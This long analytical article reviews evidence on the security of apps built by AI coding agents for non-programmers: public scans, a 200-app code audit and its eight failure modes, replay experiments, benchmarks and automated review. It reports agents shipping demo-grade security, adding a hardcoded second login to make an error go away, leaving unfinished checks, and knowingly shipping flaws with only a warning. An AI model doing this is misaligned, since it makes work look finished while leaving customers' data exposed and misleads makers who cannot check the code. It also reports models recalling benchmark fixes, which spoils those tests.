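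Nearly all of these tests checked only what someone can access without logging in, so they would miss a flaw that lets any logged-in user read every record.

Claroc asked Grok to build a customer list for a sales team of four, and Grok added a Google sign-in. But an account that nobody had invited could read, edit and delete the customers' records. A scan for apps that open without a sign-in would have missed this flaw. Claroc did not try signing in to other people's apps, for legal reasons, so nobody knows how many of the 1,993 apps that asked for a login had the same flaw.

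Lederer found a related flaw in two Replit apps, one holding bookings and the other health information. Both apps numbered their records in order and didn't check who was requesting them, so changing the number in a request brought up someone else's record. A scanner that only tests Supabase tables would have missed the flaw in both.

Scans therefore probably undercount faulty authorisation, even where they wrongly count public content as leaks. Like the GitHub sample, they don't show whether an app's maker could program.

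### The comparison with start-ups

Programmers' apps fail too, so a failure rate for AI-built apps alone does not show that AI made them worse. Only one scan has included a comparison group. It used the same scanner as Lederer's and found a critical flaw in 64 of 1,169 AI-built apps (5.5%) and in none of the start-ups tested for comparison. The report gives the number of start-ups as 200 in its table but 100 in its text.

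A small group of start-ups can show no failures even if the true failure rate is above zero. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of start-ups. This rate is about 1.5% for 200 start-ups and about 3% for 100.

Both are below 5.5%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. If start-ups failed as often as the AI-built apps, the chance of finding no failures in 200 start-ups would be 0.945²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 80,000. Even with 100 start-ups, it would be about 1 in 290.

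A harder problem is that the start-ups may not have used the same kind of database. In the scan that Lederer describes, 183 of the 190 critical findings concerned row-level security in Supabase. A company whose browser code never contacts the database directly cannot fail that test, even if its programmers are careless. Established start-ups with their own engineers probably use such designs more often, so the comparison may reflect the choice of database more than the quality of AI-written code.

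If the 64 flawed apps had the same mix of flaws as Lederer's findings, only two or three of them had a critical flaw unrelated to Supabase, or about 0.2% of the 1,169 apps. At that rate, the expected number of failures among 200 start-ups is about 0.4, so finding none would not be surprising.

UpGuard's 5.4% for Supabase sites in general is almost identical to the 5.5% for AI-built apps, but the figures are not comparable enough to show that AI makes no difference. UpGuard tried roughly one table per site and its sample included many AI-built apps, while some of the 1,169 apps presumably had no Supabase database. A proper comparison would test AI-built and hand-written apps of similar age and purpose on the same database.

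Evidence from before vibe coding suggests that letting browsers query a database directly causes trouble by itself. Willison (2024), in *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability*, describes a scan of apps built on Firebase, a Google service that works this way and relies on access rules to protect the database. Researchers found about 124 million unprotected records across 900 sites, including 20 million passwords, many of them in plain text. Willison was writing almost a year before Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding", and he attributes the mistakes to development teams.

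The researchers also told the owners of those sites what was wrong, but only 24% of them released a fix. A salon owner who gets a similar email from a stranger may well think it is a scam.

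## Code audits and how the flaws got in

A scan tests an app from outside, while an audit starts from the source code. Auditors can find flaws behind a login, and the code's saved history may show when each flaw appeared and what the AI was working on at the time. In the largest audit of AI-built apps so far, Deng and colleagues found that 182 of 200 apps (91.0%) had at least one flaw an attacker could use.

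### How the audit worked

The researchers collected 9,041 almost entirely AI-written repositories from GitHub. Of these, 8,695 were web apps, and 984 of the web apps were live. The researchers picked the 200 apps at random from the live ones. A sample of that size puts the true rate among the 984 between about 86% and 94%, so sampling error is not a serious worry.

Each app went through four AI audits. Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every app twice, using a different set of security guidance each time. The agents produced far more reports than there were flaws:

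| Stage | Reports remaining |
|---|---|
| Raw reports from the 800 audits | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and dropping flaws that an AI had not introduced | 2,125 |
| After an AI agent checked whether an attacker could use each flaw | 1,287 |
| After two human reviewers both agreed that an attacker could | 1,186 |

The checking agent traced a visitor's input through the code and tried to send the live app a harmless request that would trigger the flaw. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed what was left, independently of each other.

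About 44% of the 2,125 candidates failed these checks. A salon owner who asks an AI whether the booking app is secure may get a list with a similar share of mistakes, and has no good way to tell which items are real. Unchecked lists can also get very long. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) ran one AI scanner over seven of their own prototypes and reported 970 security issues. None had more than about 6,000 lines of code, so that is at least 23 issues per 1,000 lines, against 0.41 in the audit of the 200 apps. The prototypes are unlikely to be fifty times worse than those apps.

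AI auditors may also overlook flaws in AI-written code, because a model that leaves out a rule when writing code may also fail to check for it when auditing. Using models from two companies reduces this risk somewhat. Deng and colleagues also had two outside security researchers audit 20 of the apps without seeing the AI's reports, and the researchers found nothing the AI had not reported. From this, Deng and colleagues infer a miss rate below 15%, but that figure limits the share of apps in which a human would find more flaws, not the share of flaws missed. On Juice Shop, a practice app deliberately filled with known flaws, the method found 95.7% of them. That result slightly overstates how well the method works, since Juice Shop is famous and the models' training data probably described many of its flaws.

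Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, gives a reason to keep some hand testing. He ran conventional scanners on twelve small apps written by Claude Code, checking the code, its dependencies and the running app, and then tested each app by hand. Only the hand tests found the most severe flaw. A conventional scanner has no information about who should see a record or whether a customer should be able to change a price, though an AI auditor can at least guess from the rest of the code.

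### What the 91% counts

An app counts towards the 91% if it has at least one exploitable flaw of any severity. This test is much looser than whether strangers can read private data, so the figure is far above the 2% to 21% that most scans suggest.

The reviewers rated 219 of the 1,186 flaws critical and 561 high, which together make up 65.77% of the total. The share of apps with at least one such flaw could be different. The mix of ratings also depends on what a researcher counts as a flaw. Andročec rated 46 of his 75 confirmed findings (61%) low, partly because he included missing browser protections and similar settings, whereas only 9% of the flaws in the larger audit were rated low.

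Broken access control, or failure of authorisation, was the largest class, with 339 flaws in 64% of the apps. Of these, 261 were in server code, which a scan that only lists a database's tables would not test. Injection came next, with 199 flaws in 54% of the apps. Injection here means that a visitor's text runs as a database command or as a script in someone's browser, and does not include prompt injection. Another 176 flaws were failures of authentication.

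Bigger apps had more flaws. Apps with more than 20,000 lines of code averaged 12.4 flaws, and those with 5,000 or fewer averaged 2.1. A simple booking app would probably be nearer the low end, although only 15 of the 200 apps had 5,000 lines or fewer.

### Eight ways in

Two of the paper's authors reviewed the code, comments and history behind every flaw and recorded how it seemed to have got in. They identified eight "failure modes". The paper gives the share of serious flaws for seven of these, and the share for the eighth, hallucination, can be found by subtraction.

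| Failure mode | Flaws | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 658 | 383 |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 | 137 |
| Incomplete change propagation | 110 | 73 |
| Function-fix side effects | 100 | 77 |
| User-dependent security | 72 | 48 |
| Forgotten obligations | 50 | 45 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 8 |
| Insecure instructions | 9 | 9 |

**Hidden security rules** are requirements that the user never stated and that make no visible difference when the AI ignores them. Programmers know, for example, that the server has to repeat any check the browser makes. One of the audited apps wrote text from an outside service straight into a web page without neutralising any code in it, so attackers could run a script in a visitor's browser. A non-programmer won't ask for protection against this. A guardrail therefore has to supply the rule unasked, through the model's training, the harness's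 standing instructions, or ready-made components that apply it automatically, such as one that switches on row-level security for every new table.

**Demo-oriented design** means that the AI built something to look right in a demonstration. One app kept secret login tokens in the visitor's browser and "encrypted" them with base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. The code included a comment that this was for a demo. That might be acceptable until the app has real customers, but the agent may never receive that information. On a hosted platform, the maker has to press a publish button, and the platform could then refuse to publish an app that still contains demo security.

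**Incomplete change propagation** occurs when an agent applies a change to only some of the code that needs it. One agent added a key check to a new group of server functions but left 11 older functions without one. A reviewer, human or AI, who looks only at the latest change would see a correct check and miss the flaw, which is in code the agent didn't touch. So the guardrail has to re-examine the whole app whenever a security rule changes. Alternatively, the server could refuse every request unless the code specifically allows it, so that a forgotten function would stop working instead of staying open.

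**Function-fix side effects** come from debugging. When one app had trouble with its Supabase login, the agent added a second login with a fixed username and password written into the code. This looks like success to the maker because the error is gone. Asking the maker to approve the fix is unlikely to help much, because the maker wanted the error gone. The harness would have to detect that a change removes or loosens a control and make the agent find another fix.

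**User-dependent security** covers steps that the agent left to the user. One app exported its database to backup files containing names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. A programmer would have known to keep these files off GitHub, but the user uploaded them to a public repository. In a case like this, the tool should do the step itself or block the upload. Platforms that handle storage and hosting can take over most of these steps, but people who run a coding agent on their own computer must do more of them themselves.

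**Forgotten obligations** are jobs that the agent put off and never returned to. One login page let in anyone who typed a registered email address, because the database had no place for passwords yet. The agent had left a note in the code to add the password check later. Nine in ten of these flaws were of critical or high severity. They should be among the easiest to catch, since the agent has often written down what is missing. Searching the code for such notes before publication would take little effort. But even if the search caught every forgotten obligation and every demo shortcut, it would find only 224 of the 1,186 flaws, or 19%.

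**Hallucination** here means security code that relies on something the AI made up. One app called an encryption function that does not exist, and its error handling let it keep storing secrets without effective encryption. Most invented functions break the app and get fixed, so the ones that remain fail without breaking it. A guardrail has to test whether the protection works, because a check that only looks for encryption code would pass this app.

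With **insecure instructions**, unlike hidden rules, the user mentioned security but got it wrong. In one project's instruction file, the user told the agent to put an OpenAI key in the code and disguise it with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a place or two along the alphabet, and the agent did so. To prevent this, the model or harness would have to refuse a direct instruction from the app's owner, or at least explain the problem and offer a safe alternative.

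### How far to trust the causes

The two authors' initial labels agreed well, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They applied the labels consistently but may still have misidentified the causes, since they worked from the code and its history and did not interview the makers.

This probably inflates the largest category. A reader can recognise a demo shortcut if the agent left a comment saying "for demo", but without the comment the same flaw looks like a rule that nobody thought of. Deng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with insecure instructions, which they could spot only when the instruction had survived in the repository. On a hosted platform the maker types instructions into a chat, which need not be saved in the repository, so bad instructions may be much more common than nine in 1,186.

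If some of the 658 flaws began as bug fixes or demo shortcuts, telling the model the rules at the start would prevent fewer of them than the count suggests. The paper also tests several remedies directly in a replay experiment.

All 200 apps had public source code, which most makers have no reason to publish. Some of the user-dependent flaws, such as the uploaded backups, could happen only because the code was public, so that category may be smaller among apps with private code. The study also did not check the makers' skill, so experts who read every line of code may have built some of the apps.

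Deng and colleagues compared apps made with Claude Code and apps made with Lovable, and found similarly high rates of flaws and a similar ranking of causes. This is only weak evidence that the maker's skill makes little difference. Lovable's users are presumably less technical on average, but those who put their code on GitHub may well be the technical ones.

### The missing comparison

Like most of the scans, the audit has no comparison group of human-written apps. The paper prints its results beside general figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security. By OWASP's count, access control failures affect 3.74% of applications, against 64% in the audit. The paper warns against comparing the figures directly because the methods differ so much, so they don't show that AI-built apps are 17 times worse. Four AI audits per app, followed by hand checking, would find many flaws in human-written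 software too.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did use a proper comparison group in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for code with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" that credited an AI tool. They matched each piece to human code of similar length in the same project and programming language, written before the project's first known use of AI. On more than 50 measures, the AI and human code differed much less than earlier laboratory studies had suggested, though the security results varied with the programming language.

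This is reasonable evidence that AI-written code need not be much worse than human code, but weak evidence about makers' apps. The AI was adding functions and files to established projects, and the paper attributes the small differences it found to developers using AI carefully. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment have at least opened the file. The human code is also older, so some of the differences may come from changes in programming habits rather than from who wrote the code.

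Few other studies compare the security of human and AI code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) describes direct comparisons as narrow and adds one covering Python, Java and C, but the apps in the audit were mostly written in JavaScript and related languages.

No published audit compares whole AI-built apps with human-written ones of similar size, age and purpose. Such a comparison would not be especially hard to do. The AI part of the audit of 200 apps took about 128 hours of computing time, and the same procedure would work on 200 older apps from GitHub. Most of the labour would be human review.

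### Figures from professional code

Without such a comparison, articles about vibe coding often use two figures from professional software development. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026), a paper proposing a security check for vibe-coded software, cites both.

For *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, examined 470 pull requests, which are proposed changes to an existing project. It counted an average of 10.83 issues in pull requests written with AI and 6.45 in human ones, a ratio of about 1.7. Security issues were "up to 2.74×" as common in the AI pull requests, where 2.74 is the worst result among several types of security issue. According to Xie, that figure applies to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in other people's browsers.

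CodeRabbit could not confirm who had written the code in each pull request. It looked for signs of AI and assumed that the 150 pull requests without any were human work. If some of those also contained AI code, the real ratio is higher than 1.7. But CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, so if the AI pull requests were longer, they would contain more issues for that reason alone.

Even if the multiplier were exact, it would not apply to the salon's app. A pull request changes a project that already has a design, and someone usually reviews it before it reaches users. For the salon's app, the AI also decides how logins work and what the server checks, and nobody reviews the result. There is also no human-written version of the app to use as a baseline for the 1.7 multiplier, since without the AI the owner would probably have bought a booking service or kept using a paper diary.

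The other figure is a count of publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reported in April 2026 that researchers at the university had traced 74 of them to AI coding tools, 14 of them critical and 25 high. Their tracker starts from the change that fixed a vulnerability, finds the earlier change that introduced it, and checks that change for an AI tool's signature. It then uses a language model to assess whether the AI's change caused the problem. A later version of the tracker, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, listed 78 cases up to 24 March 2026.

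The total is certainly too low, because some tools leave no signature and people can remove the signatures that others leave. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*) that the true number was probably five to ten times higher. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which relies heavily on vibe coding and has more than 300 security advisories. His team could confirm only about 20 cases there. Claude Code tops the list largely because it always leaves a signature.

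Tracing a flaw to its origin is also hard. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) calls automatic attribution unreliable because the usual tools attribute a flaw to whichever lines the fix alters, and AI agents only partly solve this problem. A missing access check is especially hard to trace because the fix may add new lines without altering any old ones. This matters more for the tracker, which has to separate AI changes from human ones in mixed projects, than for the 200 apps, where an AI wrote nearly everything.

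The tracker's count does not show how often AI introduces flaws. By late March, the tracker had examined 46,831 advisories and linked 78 of them, under 0.2%, to AI. As Zhao explained in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, his team could not detect AI in the remaining cases, but that does not establish that people wrote the code.

The growth in the count is just as hard to interpret. The monthly total rose from six in January 2026 to 35 in March, but programmers were also using these tools much more over that period. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), an article from the Asia-Pacific internet registry, adds that vulnerability records in general are rising partly because people have begun to examine software they used to ignore.

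The count barely covers makers' apps. The tracker looks for signatures from Lovable, Bolt and Replit, but its monthly chart names none of them. Its recent entries include a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that an attacker could exploit only by physically interfering with a chip. According to the Vibe Security Radar methods page, the tracker can analyse only flaws that someone has publicly disclosed and fixed in public code. If the salon's booking app leaked its customer list, there would most likely be no advisory or public fix to trace.

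## Experiments that vary the model, the prompt and the tooling

An audit can show how a flaw probably got into an app, but not whether a better model or a different request would have prevented it. Testing that requires giving an agent the same task repeatedly and changing one thing at a time.

### Replaying 70 flaws

Deng and colleagues drew 70 flaws at random from their own audit, covering every failure mode except hallucination, which is hard to reproduce on demand. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature. They then checked by hand whether the same flaw or a similar one appeared.

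The baseline combined a mid-range OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with a standard harness and a short request like one a non-expert might type. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing from the baseline. Running everything three times gave 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs, or 210 per set-up.

| Set-up | What changed | Runs in which the flaw returned | Difference from baseline, in points | Simple 95% margin |
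|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 25.7% | | |
| Production prompt | Request adds "ready for production" | 11.0% | −14.8 | ±7.3 |
| Hardened harness | Harness adds a ready-made set of security instructions | 11.9% | −13.8 | ±7.4 |
| Polished prompt | Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | −2.9 | ±8.2 |
| Self-check prompt | Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | −1.9 | ±8.3 |
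| Stronger model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% | +0.5 | ±8.4 |
| Weaker model | GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% | +13.8 | ±8.9 |
| Detailed prompt | Request includes technical instructions | 45.7% | +20.0 | ±9.0 |

The margins come from the usual formula for the difference between two shares, 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/210 + p₂(1 − p₂)/210). By that formula, the production prompt's true gain is between 7 and 22 points.

The formula treats the 210 runs as independent, which makes the margins too narrow. The runs are three repeats each of 70 flaws, and some flaws return nearly every time while others almost never do. If the repeats added no information, the effective sample would be 70 and every margin would be √3 times wider, or 12.6 points for the production prompt. The correct margins are somewhere between the two. Using the same 70 flaws for every set-up also reduces the effect of chance on the comparison.

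Three results exceed even the widest margin of error: the gains from the production prompt and the hardened harness, and the harm from the detailed prompt. The weaker model's 14-point difference falls just short, but it would be odd to read a gap that large as no effect.

The 0.5-point gap between the middle and the stronger model comes from a single run out of 210, so it is noise. The small gains from the polished and self-check prompts are also noise.

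These figures measure how often known flaws returned, not how often AI writes insecure apps. Each of the 70 flaws had already occurred once, and the replay didn't count new ones. The flawed apps in the audit had a median of six flaws. If a similar app had six independent chances for a flaw to return, the chance of at least one returning would be about 83% (1 − 0.743⁶) in the baseline and about 50% (1 − 0.89⁶) with the production prompt.

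The production prompt worked best on flaws involving hidden security rules, which recurred in 4 of 66 runs instead of 16. Flaws that began as bug fixes recurred most often, in 13 of 27 baseline runs, 7 of 27 with the production prompt and 7 of 27 with the hardened harness. Hidden-rule flaws make up a smaller share of the sample than of the audit, but correcting for this would change the overall recurrence rates only slightly, to 25% for the baseline, 8% for the production prompt and 11% for the hardened harness.

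Each run was a single task with a fresh request. Typing "ready for production" only once, at the start of a week-long conversation, may help a maker less, because harnesses shorten long conversations and can drop early instructions. A platform could avoid that by adding the phrase to every request.

The least expected result is that the detailed prompt made security worse. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' records that technical instructions made the agent follow the request more literally and use less of its own judgement about security. The instructions did not mention the flaw, but if they closely described the original app's design, they may also have led the agent to repeat the original mistake, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, a salon owner who asks a chatbot to turn "build me a booking app" into a professional specification may get a less secure app, even if the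 specification looks more responsible.

The weaker model matters because makers may be using a similar one. Replit's default mode runs on a model from the same low-cost Luna line, though possibly a different version. The 39.5% does not apply directly to Replit, which has its own harness and switches to stronger models for some tasks.

### Known risks and mixed repeats

The flaw came back in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of those (20.7%), the agent had explicitly noted the risk and shipped the flaw anyway, often with a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. A maker will probably never see a code comment that a programmer might act on.

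Deng and colleagues want the harness to stop the agent from finishing while a risk it has noted is unresolved. Even if that worked every time, it would have prevented only those 90 failures and lowered the overall failure rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, because the agent's record contained no such acknowledgement in the other 344 failed runs. The researchers looked for acknowledgements only in failed runs, so the 20.7% does not show how often noticing a risk leads to a fix.

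The same request can also produce safe code one time and unsafe code the next. Of the 560 combinations of flaw and set-up, 123 (22%) gave mixed results across three identical repeats. Language models usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates. A small early difference, such as which file the agent opens first, can lead to a different design.

One clean result is therefore weak evidence. A flaw with a one-in-three chance of appearing would be absent from three versions in a row about 30% of the time. For the same reason, if the AI rewrites the booking page of the salon's app after a check on Monday, that check reveals little about Tuesday's version.

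### Scoring working code and safe code separately

The replay's results do not cover whether the agent's features worked, so some of the safety gained with the production prompt could in principle have come from broken features. Several benchmarks measure both functionality and security. An agent writes code from a description, then hidden functional tests check whether the code works and hidden security tests check whether an attack succeeds. The useful figure is the share of tasks that pass both kinds of test, because an empty file would pass most security tests.

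Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, had models write the server side of 28 small applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. These tasks are closer to building a maker's app than those in most benchmarks, because the model starts from scratch. On average, about half of the working solutions were insecure. The models tested are now well out of date.

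*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features in real Python projects. A programmer had originally written each feature with a security flaw, which someone later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-Agent harness produced working code most often, in 57.0% of tasks, but its code was both working and secure in only 11.8%.

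Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human had got wrong, so the original programmers would have scored zero. Their result therefore does not show that 88% of AI-written code is insecure, or that AI writes worse code than people. Benchmarks of this kind are better for comparing models and prompts than for estimating risk.

They can also miss flaws. Most test only for the historical flaw, so an agent that avoids it but makes a different mistake still passes. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also checks for new flaws that the agent introduces, and it reconstructs the exact point at which a programmer made the original mistake. Its tasks are in C and C++, though, which makers' web apps rarely use.

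*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), the newest and broadest of these benchmarks, turned 150 real flaws into 450 tasks in seven languages. Each flaw yields three tasks, in which the agent fills in a function, writes a whole file, or rebuilds a larger part of the project. The agents get task descriptions with no mention of security. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks, the highest share, and the other five did so for 16.4% to 24.7%.

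These rates are low partly because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured hard cases. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six evaluated and was also used to help write the tests. Qwen ranked in the middle, which is some reassurance that the results weren't biased in its favour.

Agents did best on memory errors, which they could fix by adding a check next to the code they were writing. They did worst where safety depended on a policy that nobody had stated. In tasks about exposing information, only one attempt in 144 was both working and secure. A typical case for the salon would be a booking page that shows only free times but also sends every customer's phone number to the browser. The page works, and someone who asks an agent to "build me a booking app" hasn't specified which data to hold back.

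Code written for larger tasks was not less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol did best when it rebuilt part of a project, and nearly a third of those attempts both worked and were secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling in missing code tends to copy the surrounding design, including its flaw. That is mildly encouraging for apps built from scratch, but makers keep changing their apps after the first version, and the agent is then working with existing code too.

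### Whether the gap has narrowed

Endor Labs, a company that sells a security tool for coding agents, has run an extended version of SusVibes on new models throughout 2026. The early scores below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the three latest come from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

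| Model and harness | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code | Working but insecure, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-Agent (tested February) | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor (March) | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor (April) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% | 41% |
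| GPT-6 Astra, Codex (September) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code (September) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | 50% |

As models improved, the share of working code that is also secure tripled between Sonnet 4 and Fable 5.1. But newer agents also finish more tasks, so the share of tasks that end in working but insecure code, which a maker who keeps whatever works would accept, is about the same for Fable 5.1 as for Sonnet 4. That share was much higher in between, because Opus 4.6 produced much more working code with hardly any gain in security.

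Haynes describes the rise in the secure share of working code, from roughly 30% to roughly 42%, as a step change. That description fits each new model when compared with its direct predecessor. But Opus 5, which is older than both, had already reached 44%, so progress on this measure may have stalled. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

The ranking at the top is uncertain. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, gives Fable 5.1 a secure score of 36.9% instead of 37.4%, a difference of one task. Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is about six tasks out of 179, which could easily be due to chance.

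The scores are also harder to interpret because the fixes are public, and a model may have seen them in training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that before Endor Labs removed solutions it judged to be recalled or looked up, Opus 5's secure score was 46.4% and Fable 5.1's was 41.3%. Counting every such solution as a failure is strict, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks unaided. Memory can also make a model's code less secure. Wu and colleagues found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory with the flaw still in it.

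The harness may also matter. Opus 4.8 produced working, secure code on 20.7% of tasks in Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code, though this 11-task gap could be due to chance.

### Asking for secure code

The production prompt in the replay did not mention security. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence in which they directly asked for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities" as well as functional.

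The share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, by 17 points for GLM-5.3 and by 16 points for Qwen3.8-Max, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share with working code, secure or not, changed by at most about three points in either direction. With 450 tasks, the three large gains are far too big to be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues had a less encouraging result with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Their standard prompt already contained a general reminder about security. When they also had the agent pick likely weaknesses from a list before starting, the number of secure solutions out of 186 rose by five, but the number of working ones fell by 13. When they told it the exact type of weakness to avoid, the number of secure solutions rose by six and the number of working ones fell by three.

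The two studies are compatible because Zhao and colleagues measured what further guidance adds to a security reminder, whereas Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the reminder itself. Newer models may also be better at acting on a reminder. The older finding that security instructions break features should therefore not discourage anyone from adding a one-sentence reminder.

Even the best of the four agents still failed more than half of the tasks with the reminder. The reminder helped most with flaws that have a standard fix. Information exposure remained one of the weakest categories, which makes sense, because an agent can't tell from "be secure" that phone numbers are private and appointment times are not. The salon owner knows this and can say so without knowing any code, but none of these experiments tested a prompt that specified which data was private.

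### Short snippets and whole apps

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has published the best-known evidence that progress on security has stalled. It gives models short coding tasks that don't mention security. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% across four rounds of tests and more than 100 models, compared with 55% in the first report.

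The latest round alone supports Veracode's point, which matters because an average over all rounds would move slowly even if the newest models were much better. GPT-5.5 led that round with 68%, six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%, and none scored lower, so the round's average must be between 53% and 60%. MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports that GPT-5 reasoning models had already reached 70% or more in an earlier round.

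Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 56%, against 51% for the rest. Models made for coding did no better than general ones. Veracode tested the models without a harness that lets them run and revise their code, so its results are better evidence of what models tend to write than of what ends up in a maker's app.

Studies differ on how often AI-generated code contains injection flaws. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives pass rates of 15% for cross-site scripting, which affects browsers, and 83% for SQL injection, which affects databases. When the security company Tenzai had agents build whole apps, it found neither flaw in any of them.

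Tenzai gave Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin the same prompts for three apps. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 flaws in the resulting 15 apps. According to a talk summary from AppSec Day Israel (2026), the apps lacked cross-site scripting flaws because the agents properly used common web frameworks, which made visitors' text harmless even though the agents often failed to clean it.

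Fifteen apps are too few to call the problem solved, because finding no such flaw in 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. Deng and colleagues also found injection flaws of some kind in over half of the apps they audited.

Frameworks don't supply the rules of a particular business. Four of the five agents built a shop that accepted orders for negative quantities, and three allowed negative prices. All five also let an attacker make the app's server send requests to any address, a flaw called server-side request forgery, which Tenzai had designed its test to elicit. Newer models have not got much better at avoiding this flaw. In Wu and colleagues' tests, only three of 126 attempts at tasks that risked it produced code that both worked and was secure.

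Tenzai had hoped to find out which tool was safest, but its researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, "We don't really have a winner." The test could hardly have identified one, because each agent built each app only once, and the replay shows how much identical attempts can differ.

DryRun Security, another vendor, ran a similar test in which three agents built two apps step by step. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports at least one flaw in 26 of the 30 sets of changes. That count came from DryRun's scanner and may include false alarms.

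### Automated review

Better prompts and models still leave flaws, which a scanner or another AI might catch. To be useful, this reviewer has to find most of the flaws without raising so many false alarms that the real flaws are hard to find.

The strongest results come from the audit of 200 apps. Its AI reviewers missed few of the known flaws in a practice app but raised many false alarms on real apps. An AI agent then tried to trigger each reported flaw, which eliminated most of the false alarms without human help, and human reviewers rejected only 8% of the remaining reports. The agent may also have discarded reports of real flaws, which the human reviewers would not have noticed because they checked only the reports it passed.

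This took about 39 minutes of computing time and 14 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per app, before the human review. A platform could reasonably use that much computing on an app that stores customer records, though perhaps not after every small change.

The self-check prompt in the replay had almost no effect by comparison. The agent was told to review its changes, with no mention of security, whereas the auditing agents had detailed security guidance and looked at the whole app. The two results are compatible because an agent can often find a flaw when asked to look for flaws but still overlook it while finishing a feature.

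AI reviewers have done worse on other tests. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* gives each model a single score that combines the share of flaws it finds and the share of its reports that are correct. The leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 35.58. If that score is an average of the two shares on a scale of 100, at least one of them was below 36%. The benchmark uses flaws from application code, which is probably a harder test than a famous practice app.

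Simpler scanners do well on a narrower job. Xie tested VibeGuard, a program that inspects a project just before publication for exposed keys, files that should not be public and risky outside packages. On eight small projects, it found all 17 planted problems and raised two false alarms. Xie built both the tool and the projects, and expects real code to be harder. The tool would have caught a secret key in the salon's app, but it does not check whether one customer can read another's bookings.

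Scanners that only read code can also be easy to pass. Wu and colleagues' security experts found that some tests in an existing security collection checked the program's text and would accept a solution that merely added certain comments. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program.

A second model could help, because different models make different mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of the six agents solved 44.0% of the tasks securely, while the best single agent solved 25.1%. But someone would have to identify a secure solution among the six, and no agent produced one for the other 56% of tasks.

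Companies can still fall back on human review. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions for $672, and 67 of them were secure. Haynes estimates that reviewing all 156 to find the secure ones would cost $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour. A salon owner has no engineer to do this and will more likely paste the scanner's findings back into the chat and ask the AI to fix them. None of these tests measured how often that works, or how often a false alarm leads the agent to break code that was fine.

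## Studies of the people who build the apps

Many guardrails work only if the maker reads a warning, refuses a request or picks the right sharing setting. It is hard to say how well non-programmers do these things, because researchers have mostly studied programmers. Sarkar and Drosos concluded in *Vibe coding* (2025) that expertise was essential to vibe coding successfully, but none of the videos they analysed showed a non-programmer. *(R)evolution of Programming* (2025) draws on interviews with ten experienced practitioners, and all 11 interviewees in *Good Vibrations?* (2025) had programming experience. Two other studies include non-programmers and report on them separately.

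### Makers at work

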